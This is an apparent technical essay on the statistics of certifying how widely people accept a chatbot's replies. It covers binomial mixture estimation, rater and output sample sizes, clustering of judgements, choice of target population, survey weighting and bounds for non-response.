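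The resulting uncertainty is large for panels of the usual size. Suppose a system's acceptance shares follow a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1. The average share is then 90 percent, and 61 percent of outputs have a share of at least 90 percent. With two ratings per output, even a developer with unlimited outputs could only place that 61 percent figure between about 8 and 99 percent. With five ratings, the range is 25 to 89 percent, and with 20 ratings it is still about 24 points wide. Some distributions are easier to identify. Two ratings per output are enough for the even system, since any variation between outputs would show up in the second moment.

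### Counting unanimous panels

Showing each output to five people and reporting the fraction that all five accept can overstate how many outputs nearly everyone accepts. An output that 80 percent of people accept has a 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, chance of being accepted by all five. If 80 percent of people accept each of a system's outputs, about a third of the outputs would therefore appear to be accepted by everyone, even though none reaches 90 percent acceptance.

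The error goes the other way for good outputs. Every output of the even system meets the 90 percent threshold, but only 59 percent of its panels are unanimous, compared with 81 percent for the uneven system. A developer who counts unanimous panels would conclude that the uneven system is much better, although a fifth of its outputs fail the threshold. The fraction of unanimous panels of five estimates the fifth moment, not the fraction of outputs that pass.

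Using each panel's raw percentage doesn't solve the problem, because five-person panels would give the even system's outputs scores of 100, 80, 60 percent and occasionally less, which looks like real variation between outputs. Economists know this error from measuring segregation in small firms and classrooms. D'Haultfoeuille (2021) notes that indices based on the raw minority share in each unit would indicate segregation even if people were allocated at random.

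Published evaluations report unanimity, usually to show that human ratings are consistent enough to serve as a reference. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, had three people score each answer from 0 to 2. All three gave the same score for groundedness on 89.7 percent of 39 items, and for correctness on 55.8 percent of 43 items. If, for simplicity, only two scores were possible, a unanimity rate of 89.7 percent could mean that on every item about 96 percent of people would give the same score. It could equally mean that everyone agrees on 86 percent of the items and people are evenly split on the other 14 percent.

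### Lord's test-score problem

Educational testers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A pupil who answers 12 of 15 questions correctly has an observed score of 80 percent, but the tester wants the true score, which is the percentage the pupil would get on an endless supply of such questions. In *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing*, Lord (1967) asked how to infer the distribution of true scores in a large group from their observed scores. For acceptance judgements, each output corresponds to a pupil and each rater to a question. Statisticians call the model a binomial mixture because the number of acceptances for any one output follows a binomial distribution, and the share of raters who would accept an output varies between outputs.

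Lord proved that testing even infinitely many pupils would not determine the distribution, since an *n*-question test determines only the distribution's first *n* moments. He argued that this matters little in practice if the true distribution is smooth. Two distributions with the same first *n* moments have the same best-fitting polynomial of degree *n*. With 15 or more questions, this polynomial should follow any smooth curve closely, so two smooth distributions with the same moments must both be close to it and therefore to each other.

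This argument is much weaker for a panel of five. A polynomial of degree five can miss much of a curve's shape, and the distribution of acceptance shares may not be smooth if everyone accepts many of the outputs and far fewer people accept a few contested ones.

Lord also found that fitting the data perfectly is a mistake. In one example, 3,135 people took a 15-question test, and their observed scores formed a fairly smooth curve. The true-score distribution that reproduced this curve exactly rose and fell sharply and included negative frequencies, which are impossible. Small sampling errors in the observed scores had produced very large errors in the estimate. To fix this, Lord grouped neighbouring scores and chose the smoothest distribution that matched the grouped data.

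### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is more automatic because the analyst doesn't have to choose a degree of smoothing. It picks the distribution of acceptance shares under which the observed ratings are most probable, and it needs only the number of outputs with zero acceptances, one acceptance and so on up to *K*.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proves how accurate this method is. It measures error by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift in the shares that turns the estimated distribution into the true one. The distance between the even and uneven systems, for example, is 0.16, because turning one into the other means shifting the share by 10 percentage points for 80 percent of outputs and by 40 points for the other 20 percent.

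With *n* outputs and *K* ratings each, the error of the raw panel percentages shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, however large *n* is. The error of maximum likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/*K* as long as *K* is at most of the order of log *n*, and to 1/√(*K* log *n*) for larger panels, up to a limit that grows with *n*. Vinayak and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. Tian and colleagues had reached the 1/*K* rate earlier by matching estimated moments, but that method fails for larger panels because its estimates of the high moments become too noisy.

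These theorems assume that the outputs are independent draws and that the *K* judgements of each output are also independent. Their main advantage is that they assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. They also require new raters for each output, because if the same five people judge every output, the data reflect only those five people's tastes, however many outputs are added.

These results are not enough for a certificate. Tian and colleagues proved that, for any method, the expected error exceeds 1/(4*K*) for some distribution, where *K* is the panel size, regardless of the number of outputs. For panels of five, that is an average shift of 5 percentage points per output. Several distributions can also tie for maximum likelihood, so two analysts with the same ratings could report different fractions of passing outputs.

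A small earth mover's distance also doesn't guarantee an accurate count of the outputs that pass. If every output's share fell from 90 to 89 percent, the distance would be only 0.01, but the fraction of passing outputs would fall from 100 percent to zero. Ye and Bickel (2021) show in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* that when many units have the same value close to a cutoff, raw percentages can be badly wrong about the fraction above it, however many trials there are. In the even system, with 100 raters per output, 42 percent of outputs would score below 90 percent by chance. Ye and Bickel prove that this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*K* if the shares are spread out, with only a limited fraction in any narrow range.

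### What smoothness buys

Assuming that the distribution is smooth makes more accurate estimates possible, and Lee and Kennedy (2026) calculate how much more accurate in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*. A minimax rate is the best accuracy any method can guarantee in the worst case. They describe smoothness by a number *s*, which is roughly how many times the distribution's curve can be differentiated before it becomes rough, and study how accurately the curve's height can be estimated at a given acceptance share.

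| Ratings per output | Smallest achievable error, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| *K* ≤ log *n* | *K*^(−*s*) |
| log *n* < *K* < *n*^(2/(2*s*+1)) | [*K*(1 + log(*n*/*K*^(*s*+1/2)))]^(−*s*/2) |
| *K* ≥ *n*^(2/(2*s*+1)) | *n*^(−*s*/(2*s*+1)) |

The number of outputs doesn't appear in the first row. Lee and Kennedy prove this by adding a ripple to a flat curve. The ripple doesn't change the first *K* moments, so the ratings look the same with or without it, and no amount of data can reveal it. In the second row, the ripples affect the ratings slightly, so more outputs help to detect them. In the third row, the panels are large enough that only the number of outputs limits accuracy.

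With *s* = 2 and the unknown constants ignored, the boundaries are at about 7 and 16 ratings per output for 1,000 outputs, and about 14 and 251 for a million. Below the first boundary, doubling the panel cuts the error to a quarter. Lee and Kennedy also construct a method that achieves all these rates. It estimates the curve as a sum of polynomials and damps the high-degree terms, which are the least stable.

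The theorem applies only if the curve is smooth, and neither the even nor the uneven system has a smooth curve, because their outputs are concentrated at one or two values. It also covers only points away from 0 and 100 percent, while a good chatbot's outputs may be concentrated near 100. The height of the curve at one point is also not the same quantity as the fraction of outputs above 90 percent. Lee and Kennedy stress that their results and the earlier ones based on earth mover's distance address different questions, and that neither is a special case of the other.

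A stronger assumption, that the shares follow a beta distribution, gives a definite answer from very little data. Two ratings per output are enough to estimate both of the distribution's parameters. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (Peng, Stijven and colleagues, 2026) uses this model, along with a more flexible one built from spline curves, for HIV studies that may have fewer than ten viral sequences per person. But the answer depends heavily on the model. With two ratings per output, a beta model estimates that 77 percent of outputs pass both for the uneven system, where the true figure is 80 percent, and for the system with 16 good outputs in every 17, where it is 94 percent.

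Peng and colleagues also require that the number of observations per unit be unrelated to what the study is measuring. Developers break this rule when they call in extra raters only for outputs on which the first few disagree. Panels may otherwise differ in size. In simulations in *Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters with Trial Heterogeneity* (2025), using all available trials produced less bias than cutting every unit down to the smallest number of trials, with almost the same random error.

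### Publishing a range

A developer who doesn't trust any of these models can still calculate the lowest fraction of passing outputs that is consistent with the ratings. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) calculates a similar bound for job discrimination. Researchers had sent a few fictitious applications to each of many employers, some with distinctively white names and some with distinctively Black ones. Four applications are too few to show that a particular employer discriminates, but the applications to all the employers together identify several moments of the distribution of callback rates. Kline and Walters searched the distributions that match those moments for the one with the least discrimination. For one experiment, they estimated that at least 85 percent of the employers who called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating.

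For acceptance, the computer would divide the range of rates from 0 to 100 percent into small steps and assign each step a fraction of the outputs. Among all assignments that match the estimated moments, it would find the one with the fewest outputs at 90 percent or above. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The calculation must also allow for sampling error in the moments. For the beta-distributed system above, with five ratings per output, this minimum would be at most about 25 percent of outputs. The method assumes that the ratings of each output are independent, which would not hold if raters could see each other's answers. Kline and Walters tested the corresponding assumption for employers, which would fail if, for instance, a firm called back the first qualified applicant and ignored the rest.

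### When an average is enough

An advantage of averages is that they can be estimated from one rating per output. If 1,000 different people each rate a different output and 900 accept, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the average acceptance rate is at least about 88 percent. The same ratings would not support a useful two-level claim.

Averages are also more stable. If acceptance of every output slips from 90 to 89 percent, the average falls by one point, but the fraction of outputs that meet a 90 percent threshold falls from 100 percent to zero. This makes averages better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot or tracking one version over time. Such comparisons can still require many raters, however, because the same raters usually judge many outputs. Pandita and Welty found that statistical tests that account for this give weaker evidence of a difference between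 systems. In one comparison on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, accounting for it raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

An average is the right figure when only the total number of rejections matters. For instance, a company estimating how many complaints to expect doesn't need to know whether they will come from a few contested replies or from all replies equally. A high enough average also proves the two-level claim, since 99.5 percent acceptance guarantees that at least 95 percent of outputs pass. An average is not enough when the developer tells users that they can expect any given reply to be widely acceptable, or when the contested replies concern the subjects people care about most.

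Between these cases, Cantelli's inequality can help. It is a version of Markov's inequality that also uses the standard deviation, which measures how far the shares typically lie from their average. If the average is 95 percent and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, at least 86 percent of outputs reach a 90 percent share, compared with the 50 percent that the average alone guarantees. Two ratings per output are enough in principle to estimate the standard deviation, but estimating one this small that way takes tens of thousands of outputs.

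## How many outputs and how many raters to sample

To certify a two-level claim, a developer has to sample outputs as well as people. Suppose the developer wants 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of a chatbot's replies each have an acceptance share of at least 90 percent. In the simplest design, the developer draws replies at random, shows each one to its own panel of 29 random adults, and certifies the claim only if no panelist rejects a reply.

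### Sixty-two outputs with 29 raters each

Call an output good if its acceptance share is at least 90 percent. If the developer could see which outputs were good, it would need 59 of them in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent. But an output just below 90 percent still has a 4.7 percent chance of unanimous acceptance by 29 raters. If the claim is false, a random output therefore passes with a probability of up to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.047, or 0.9524. The number of outputs *n* must satisfy

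0.9524ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives 62. The study needs 62 × 29 = 1,798 ratings, each from a different person.

This test is valid but almost useless. If 99 percent of people accept each output, far more than the claim requires, a panel of 29 has a 75 percent chance of being unanimous, and the chance that all 62 panels are unanimous is about 1 in 70 million. About 99.96 percent of people would have to accept each output for the system to have an even chance of passing.

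If the test allows no rejections, the panels are also a waste of money. An average acceptance rate of 99.5 percent is enough to prove the claim, and the developer can certify that average if one rater judges each of 598 outputs and none are rejected. But no test with one rater per output can reliably certify the 99 percent system, because those ratings measure only the average, and the claim can be false when the average is 99 percent. To certify that system, the developer needs panels and a rule that allows some rejections.

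### Allowing some rejections

Suppose the developer shows each of 79 outputs to 50 people and passes an output if at most three reject it. An output with just under 90 percent acceptance passes 25 percent of the time, so one panel could not certify an output by itself, but the test works because it combines 79 panels. If the claim is false, at least 5 percent of outputs have below 90 percent acceptance, and each of those fails at least 75 percent of the time. A random output then fails at least 3.7 percent of the time, and the chance that all 79 pass is below 5 percent. The 99 percent system passes this test 88 percent of the time.

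Sampling in two stages nearly halves the number of ratings needed. The developer first asks 20 people about each output and passes the output if nobody rejects it. If one to three people reject it, the developer asks 30 more and passes the output if at most three of all 50 reject it. An output with four or more rejections fails. This rule needs 84 outputs, but about four in five panels stop at 20 people for the 99 percent system. The extra raters do not increase the risk of false certification, because the developer fixes the rule in advance and the calculation accounts for it.

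| Design | Ratings | Chance of passing if every share is 99% | Chance of passing if every share is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 outputs, 1 rater each, no rejections | 598 | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |
| 62 outputs, 29 raters each, no rejections | 1,798 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 84 outputs, 20 raters each, then 30 more if needed | 2,100 to 2,500 on average | 89% | 26% |
| 79 outputs, 50 raters each, up to 3 rejections per output | 3,950 | 88% | 24% |
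| 74 outputs, 100 raters each, up to 7 rejections per output | 7,400 | Over 99.9% | 93% |

All five designs still require every sampled output to pass, so a few contested replies can prevent a true claim from being certified. Suppose people split evenly on 1 reply in 100 and 99 percent of them accept each of the rest. The claim is true, but the 79-output design certifies it only 40 percent of the time. Allowing one output to fail raises that to 57 percent, but the developer then needs 125 outputs and 6,250 ratings.

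### When one person judges several outputs

So far, we have assumed that each person judges only one output. Recruiting thousands of people for one judgement each is expensive, so most studies ask each person for several. One person's judgements tend to be alike, because that person may be stricter or more lenient than others, or may object to the same things each time.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several households in one village. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a handbook on household surveys, measure the loss with the design effect. This is the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. If each person judges *m* outputs, and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements of different outputs, the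 design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In household surveys, ρ is often 0.03 to 0.05, but it can be much higher for something like access to a clinic, which everyone in a village has or lacks together. If a tenth of people rejected every output and the rest accepted every output, ρ for acceptance would be 1, and a second rating from the same person would add no information.

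A developer can collect 1,800 ratings of 60 outputs, 30 per output, in three ways. In a crossed design, the same people judge every output. In a nested design, each output has its own raters. In a batched design, the developer splits the outputs into batches, each with its own raters. The table uses ρ = 0.1 and treats the 60 outputs as fixed, so it covers only the error in their average acceptance rate that comes from sampling people.

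| Design | People | Outputs per person | Design effect | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 30 | 60 | 6.9 | 261 |
| Batched, 6 batches of 10 outputs | 180 | 10 | 1.9 | 947 |
| Nested | 1,800 | 1 | 1 | 1,800 |

Sampling more outputs can't make up for having few people. As *m* grows, the effective number of ratings approaches the number of people divided by ρ, so 30 people are never worth more than 300 independent ratings here.

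Uneven workloads increase the design effect further. Kalton and colleagues give an example with five clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The average cluster size is 20, but the formula should use 26, the average weighted by cluster size. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is then 2.25 instead of 1.95. The same would happen if a crowdsourcing platform let one rater do 40 percent of the work.

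### One unlucky panel

The design effect describes the precision of an average. Sharing raters across outputs also creates a problem for certificates, because false certificates then tend to occur together. Suppose the same 11 percent of people reject each of 1,000 outputs, so no output deserves a certificate for 90 percent acceptance. If each output has its own 29 raters, about 34 of the 1,000 pass because none of their raters object. If one panel of 29 judges every output, there is a 3.4 percent chance that the panel includes nobody who objects, in which case all 1,000 pass. The expected number of false certificates is about 34 in both cases, but with a shared panel the actual number is either 0 or 1,000.

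If one panel of 29 raters judges all 62 outputs, the risk of falsely certifying the two-level claim can therefore reach 8.7 percent instead of staying below 5. Splitting the outputs into two batches of 31, each with its own 29 raters, lowers the maximum to 5.8 percent. With the more forgiving design of 50 raters per output, a single shared panel raises the maximum risk much more, to 26 percent, because an output with just under 90 percent acceptance has a 25 percent chance of passing and all such outputs may pass together.

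A crossed design can still support a certificate if the panel is large enough. If 36 people each judge the same 70 outputs and no rejections are allowed, the risk of a false certificate stays below 5 percent, whatever the pattern of disagreement. With 28 people or fewer, no number of outputs is enough, because a panel that small will too often include no one from a group that makes up just over 10 percent of the population.

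### Designs from radiology

Radiologists have studied these designs closely because their time and suitable patient cases are both scarce. Their studies usually compare two kinds of scan, for example by how well several readers detect disease with each. *Multi reader ROC studies with split plot designs* compares what different designs achieve with 720 readings. A crossed design with 6 readers and 60 patients has a statistical efficiency of 0.83. A design with 12 readers and 120 patients in four batches has an efficiency of 1.33, which is higher than the 1.16 of a crossed design with 1,440 readings.

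Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) likewise find in *Efficiency gain of paired split-plot designs in MRMC ROC studies* that batching achieves the same power with far fewer readings but requires more patients with verified diagnoses. This requirement hardly matters to a chatbot developer, who can generate more replies almost for free and needs no verified diagnosis to ask whether people accept them. Batching therefore looks even more attractive for acceptance studies than for radiology, provided the developer can recruit the extra people.

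A developer comparing two chatbots should have the same raters judge both, because a strict rater is strict about both and much of the strictness cancels out in the difference. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculate the effect of sharing readers in a comparison of two kinds of scan. If 8 readers each use both kinds on 134 patients, the study needs 2,144 readings for 80 percent power. With different readers for each kind, it needs 20 readers and 2,700 readings. When a developer instead compares one chatbot with a fixed threshold, the raters' strictness or leniency does not cancel out, so an unusually lenient panel makes the chatbot look better.

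Hillis and Schartz also show that generalising beyond the readers in a study requires a larger sample. With five readers, their example needs 213 patients for the conclusion to hold for other readers and patients, but 126 if it is limited to those five readers. A developer with a few regular raters might prefer the smaller sample, but the resulting certificate would cover only those raters.

### Dividing a budget between outputs and raters

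AI researchers have studied how many items (*N*) and how many ratings per item (*K*) to collect when the total number of ratings is fixed. Their recommended numbers do not transfer directly to a certificate, because their studies compare two models, while a certificate requires comparing one system with a threshold.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical models to seven datasets and used them to simulate new ratings. They simulated two AI models, one that drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters and one that drew from a slightly distorted version. The second model is worse by construction, so a good evaluation should detect the difference. They measured success by the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the two models were equally good, and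 looked for values below 0.05.

For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than collecting fewer ratings on more items. When Homan and colleagues scored each model by how far its average rating of an item was from the human average, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each. When they counted only which model came closer on each item, extra items helped more than extra ratings. These results depend on a good deal of extrapolation. Two of the main datasets have only about five ratings per item, and the researchers chose the shapes of the distributions by eye.

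*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise for five datasets in which raters choose between categories, and finds the smallest budget that gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. In the table, accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches that of the human raters, and total variation is the distance between the full distributions of answers.

| Dataset | Smallest budget for accuracy | Smallest budget for total variation |
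|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500, with 1 rating per item | 1,000, with 120 per item |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000, with 1 per item | 500, with 80 per item |
| D3code (offensiveness, raters in 21 countries) | 2,500, with 2 per item | 1,000, with 140 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend sampling more items to match a majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on new ratings, which would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

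Research on machine translation supports the opposite advice. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and drew subsets of them to simulate smaller studies. They measured how often a repeated study would confirm the first study's ranking of translation systems. One rating for each of *n* documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of *n*/2 documents. But they had only three ratings per document, so they could not test large panels, and they studied the ranking of systems rather than the absolute quality of any one system.

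### Keeping track of who rated what

Homan and colleagues and Pandita and colleagues both treated ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody had rated more than one item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty, Korn and Homan later measured how much this assumption matters by resampling real ratings in three ways. The first method draws items and raters separately and keeps each rater's judgements together across all items. It requires every rater to have rated every item, as in DICES, where 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. The second draws new raters for every item, so it ignores which ratings came from the same person. The third draws whole batches of items and then resamples the items and raters within each batch. It suits the Toxicity data, where the same people rated each batch of 20 comments.

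In one test on DICES, 30 percent of the worse model's responses were randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when the method tracked rater identity and 0.019 when it did not. Both are below 0.05, so the conclusion would be the same, but ignoring identity made the evidence look stronger than it was. When only 20 percent of the responses were altered, 25,000 ratings seemed to be enough if the method ignored identity, but no budget up to 50,000 was enough if it tracked identity. On the Toxicity data, accounting for batches raised the required budget from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for measures such as the average error in the distribution of answers.

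A developer seeking a certificate should learn from this work to record who gave each rating and to keep each person's ratings together in the analysis, but should not copy its budgets. A thousand ratings at 120 per output cover only eight outputs. Even if all eight were certainly good, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence only that at least 69 percent of outputs are good. Claiming at least 95 percent with the same confidence requires at least 59 outputs, however many people judge each one. The p-values don't help with certification either, since a p-value of 0.045 for the difference between two models doesn't show whether either model meets a 90 percent threshold.

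Public health researchers have worked on a problem closer to certification. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, calculate sample sizes and pass marks for checking data from community health workers in Rwanda, where the sampled records come in clusters. They replace the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one, which allows for correlation within clusters. If each cluster is one person judging ten outputs, with average acceptance of 90 percent and a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.2, this model implies that 57 percent of people accept all ten, compared with 35 percent if the judgements were independent. If no one rejects any output, the developer therefore needs six people instead of three to certify that level of average acceptance for those ten outputs.

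All these calculations depend on ρ, which the developer must estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variation comes from before choosing the numbers for the main study. For acceptance, some people in the pilot must judge several outputs, since a fully nested pilot contains no information about ρ. The developer can also use the estimate to set each person's workload. If recruiting and briefing one person costs as much as *C* ratings, the cheapest way to estimate average acceptance over a fixed set of outputs is to give each person about √(*C*(1 − ρ)/ρ) outputs. With *C* = 5 and ρ = 0.1, that is about seven.

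## Which population the claim is about, and how to sample it

The calculations so far assume that the raters are random draws from the population named in the claim. In practice, the developer misses people at three stages. For the voucher reply, the target population might be the country's 50 million adults. The developer recruits from a list, called the sampling frame, such as the 200,000 members of an online panel. It invites 2,000 of them, and 600 answer. The confidence level accounts only for chance in which panel members are invited. It doesn't account for differences between panel members and other adults, or between the 600 who answered and the 1,400 who didn't.

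### Users, citizens, affected people or experts

Before recruiting anyone, the developer has to decide whose acceptance counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three reasons why a company might listen to the people who rate its chatbot during training. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as a randomly chosen group that represents the public.

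Raters who merely apply the designers' views can't support a claim about what a population accepts. Coyne cites InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. That is a sensible way to apply a company's standards consistently, but approval from such raters is weak evidence of what the public accepts. The raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, had written standards to consult in borderline cases, so their judgements also partly reflect the designers' views. Nine native speakers judged the responses to the English prompts for Korea. Even if they were a random sample of Koreans judging for themselves, nine acceptances out of nine would support a claim of only 72 percent acceptance.

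The argument for making users the target population is that they read the outputs. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey of Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past month. The answers were weighted to match the AI-using public, because matching all adults would have given extra weight to the kinds of people who don't use AI. A developer who targets users must also decide whether to count someone who asks a hundred questions a day once or a hundred times. The main drawback is that people who dislike a chatbot's replies can stop using it, so acceptance among users may rise simply because the critics have left.

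Citizens are a better target population when an output affects public life. Replies about school vouchers could influence elections, whose results bind people who have never used a chatbot. The kind of authority Coyne describes also requires a representative sample of the whole public, since nobody voted for the raters or agreed to let them decide.

Applicants have the most at stake in a letter about disaster relief, but they may be only 1 percent of adults, so 99 percent of adults could accept the letter even if every applicant rejected it. Coyne adds that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. To discover such harms, having a wide range of raters matters more to a developer than having each group in its correct proportion.

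Experts are the natural choice for questions of fact, but their verdicts can differ sharply from the public's. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, compared safety labels from a company's own experts with the majority vote of a diverse group of raters for 350 chatbot conversations. The labels differed for 34 percent of the conversations. Only the expert judged the conversation unsafe in 30 percent, and only the majority did in 4 percent.

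The choice between these targets depends on whose judgement ought to matter, so no statistical method can settle it. The choice can also change whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that at least 90 percent of people accept the voucher reply, and that 95 percent of chatbot users and 70 percent of other adults do. The claim is true of users. If users make up a fraction *w* of all adults, the acceptance share among adults is 0.95*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*), which reaches 0.9 only when *w* is at least 0.8. In a country where 60 percent of adults use chatbots, the share is 85 percent and the claim about adults is false. If use later spreads to 80 percent of adults and each group's acceptance rate stays the same, the claim becomes true.

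### Probability samples and opt-in panels

In a probability sample, everyone in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. AI researchers often recruit instead from opt-in panels such as Prolific, whose members signed up to take surveys. These panels can supply hundreds of raters quickly, but their members may differ from the general population in ways that matter. For example, half of the 200 Prolific members in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used a chatbot every day, and another 29 percent used one a few times a week. The researchers decline to estimate public opinion from this sample.

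Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, then compared the weighted answers with government data on 28 subjects, including voting, health and family life. As the report's title states, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. The opt-in errors were especially large for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults, averaging more than 10 percentage points according to slides from a Washington Statistical Society lecture. If 90 percent of people accept an output, 10 percent reject it, so an error of that size could hide all the rejections in a group or double the measured rejection rate.

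Errors can also make a rare opinion look common. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* describes an opt-in poll in which about one in five young Americans seemed to deny the Holocaust. WPXI, a US television station, reported that when Pew put the statement to its probability-based panel, 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed with it. An error like this in an acceptance study would cause a reply that almost everyone accepts to fail.

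### Quotas, strata and weights

A quota is a target number of respondents of a given kind. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) used quotas for age, gender and language region in its Swiss survey, then weighted the answers to match the population on education and political orientation as well.

A panel can meet its quotas and still come from the wrong population. For *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) chose 145 people from an existing pool of chatbot raters by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. The panel met quotas based on the US adult population for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. But the researchers did not require members to be in the United States, and only 56 were recorded as taking part there.

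Stratification means dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. If each sample is proportional to the size of its group, the 29-rater rule still works. For a given overall acceptance share, the chance that all the raters accept is highest when every group has the same share, and the rule already covers that case. Researchers who want to compare groups often draw equal numbers from each instead, and then have to weight the answers before making a claim about the whole population.

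A rater's weight is proportional to the number of people the rater represents in the population. If 40 percent of adults have a degree but 80 of a developer's 100 raters do, each rater with a degree represents fewer adults than each rater without one, and so gets a smaller weight.

| | Share of population | Raters | Weight of each rater | Raters who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 80 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 78 |
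| No degree | 60% | 20 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | 14 |

Without weights, acceptance is 92 percent. With weights, it is (78 × 0.5 + 14 × 3)/100, or 81 percent.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 20 people. Q Research Software's *Kish's Effective Sample Size Formula* gives the usual measure of the loss, where *wᵢ* is the weight of rater *i*:

effective sample size = (Σ*wᵢ*)² / Σ*wᵢ*².

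The weights here add up to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100, and their squares add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9 = 200. The effective sample size is 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 responses give only as much precision as 50 equally weighted ones. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, had this problem because it reached few people with little education in the United Kingdom, India and South Africa and had to give them large weights.

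Kish's formula is useful for planning, but a developer shouldn't put the effective sample size into the exact test, because the result can be too high. Suppose 80 of 100 raters have a degree, compared with 40 percent of adults, and all 100 accept the reply. The effective sample size is 50, and 50 unanimous raters from a simple random sample would support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that at least 94 percent of adults accept it. But if every adult with a degree accepts the reply and only 86.1 percent of other adults do, the 20 raters without a degree would still all accept it 5 percent of the time. The overall share would then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.861, or 91.7 percent, so the developer can't certify more than that.

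### People who don't answer

Weighting for education corrects for having too few raters without a degree, but it doesn't help if the people without a degree who answered differ from those who didn't. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, criticize pollsters for routinely assuming there is no such difference. In the spring of 2024, a *New York Times* poll tried to reach about 410,000 voters and interviewed 4,097, a response rate of 1 percent.

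Dominitz and Manski show how much a survey can establish without that assumption. Let *r* be the fraction of the population who would answer if asked, and *m* the acceptance share among them. The other 1 − *r* might all reject or all accept, so the acceptance share in the population lies between

*rm* and *rm* + (1 − *r*).

If half the sample answers and 98 percent of those people accept, the population share could be anywhere from 49 to 99 percent. The width of this range is the non-response rate, and a larger sample doesn't narrow it. The lower end is the response rate times the share of respondents who accept. For it to reach 90 percent, the response rate must be at least 90 percent if every respondent accepts, and about 92 percent if 98 percent of them do.

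The developer can certify the claim without assuming anything about non-response by counting everyone who doesn't answer as a rejection and using the same exact test. If it invites 103 randomly chosen adults, it can certify the claim if at most five of them reject the reply or don't answer. This is feasible for the employees of one firm, but very hard for a national survey.

The possible error from non-response is usually far larger than the margin of error that pollsters publish. Another *New York Times* poll, of 1,532 voters, had a published margin of 2.8 percentage points and a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Dominitz and Manski propose a total margin that covers both sampling error and the worst possible error from non-response. Their formula gives a total margin of 49 points for this poll.

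Many statisticians consider such bounds too wide to be useful. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the survey statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds in 1953 and abandoned them for this reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends a compromise: assume a limit on how much the people who don't answer can differ from those who do. If half the sample answers and 98 percent of them accept, the 90 percent claim is true if at least 82 percent of the others would also accept. An auditor can discuss whether 82 percent is plausible. If only 1 percent answer, with the same acceptance rate, at least 89.9 percent of the others would have to accept, so the claim depends almost entirely on people who didn't answer.

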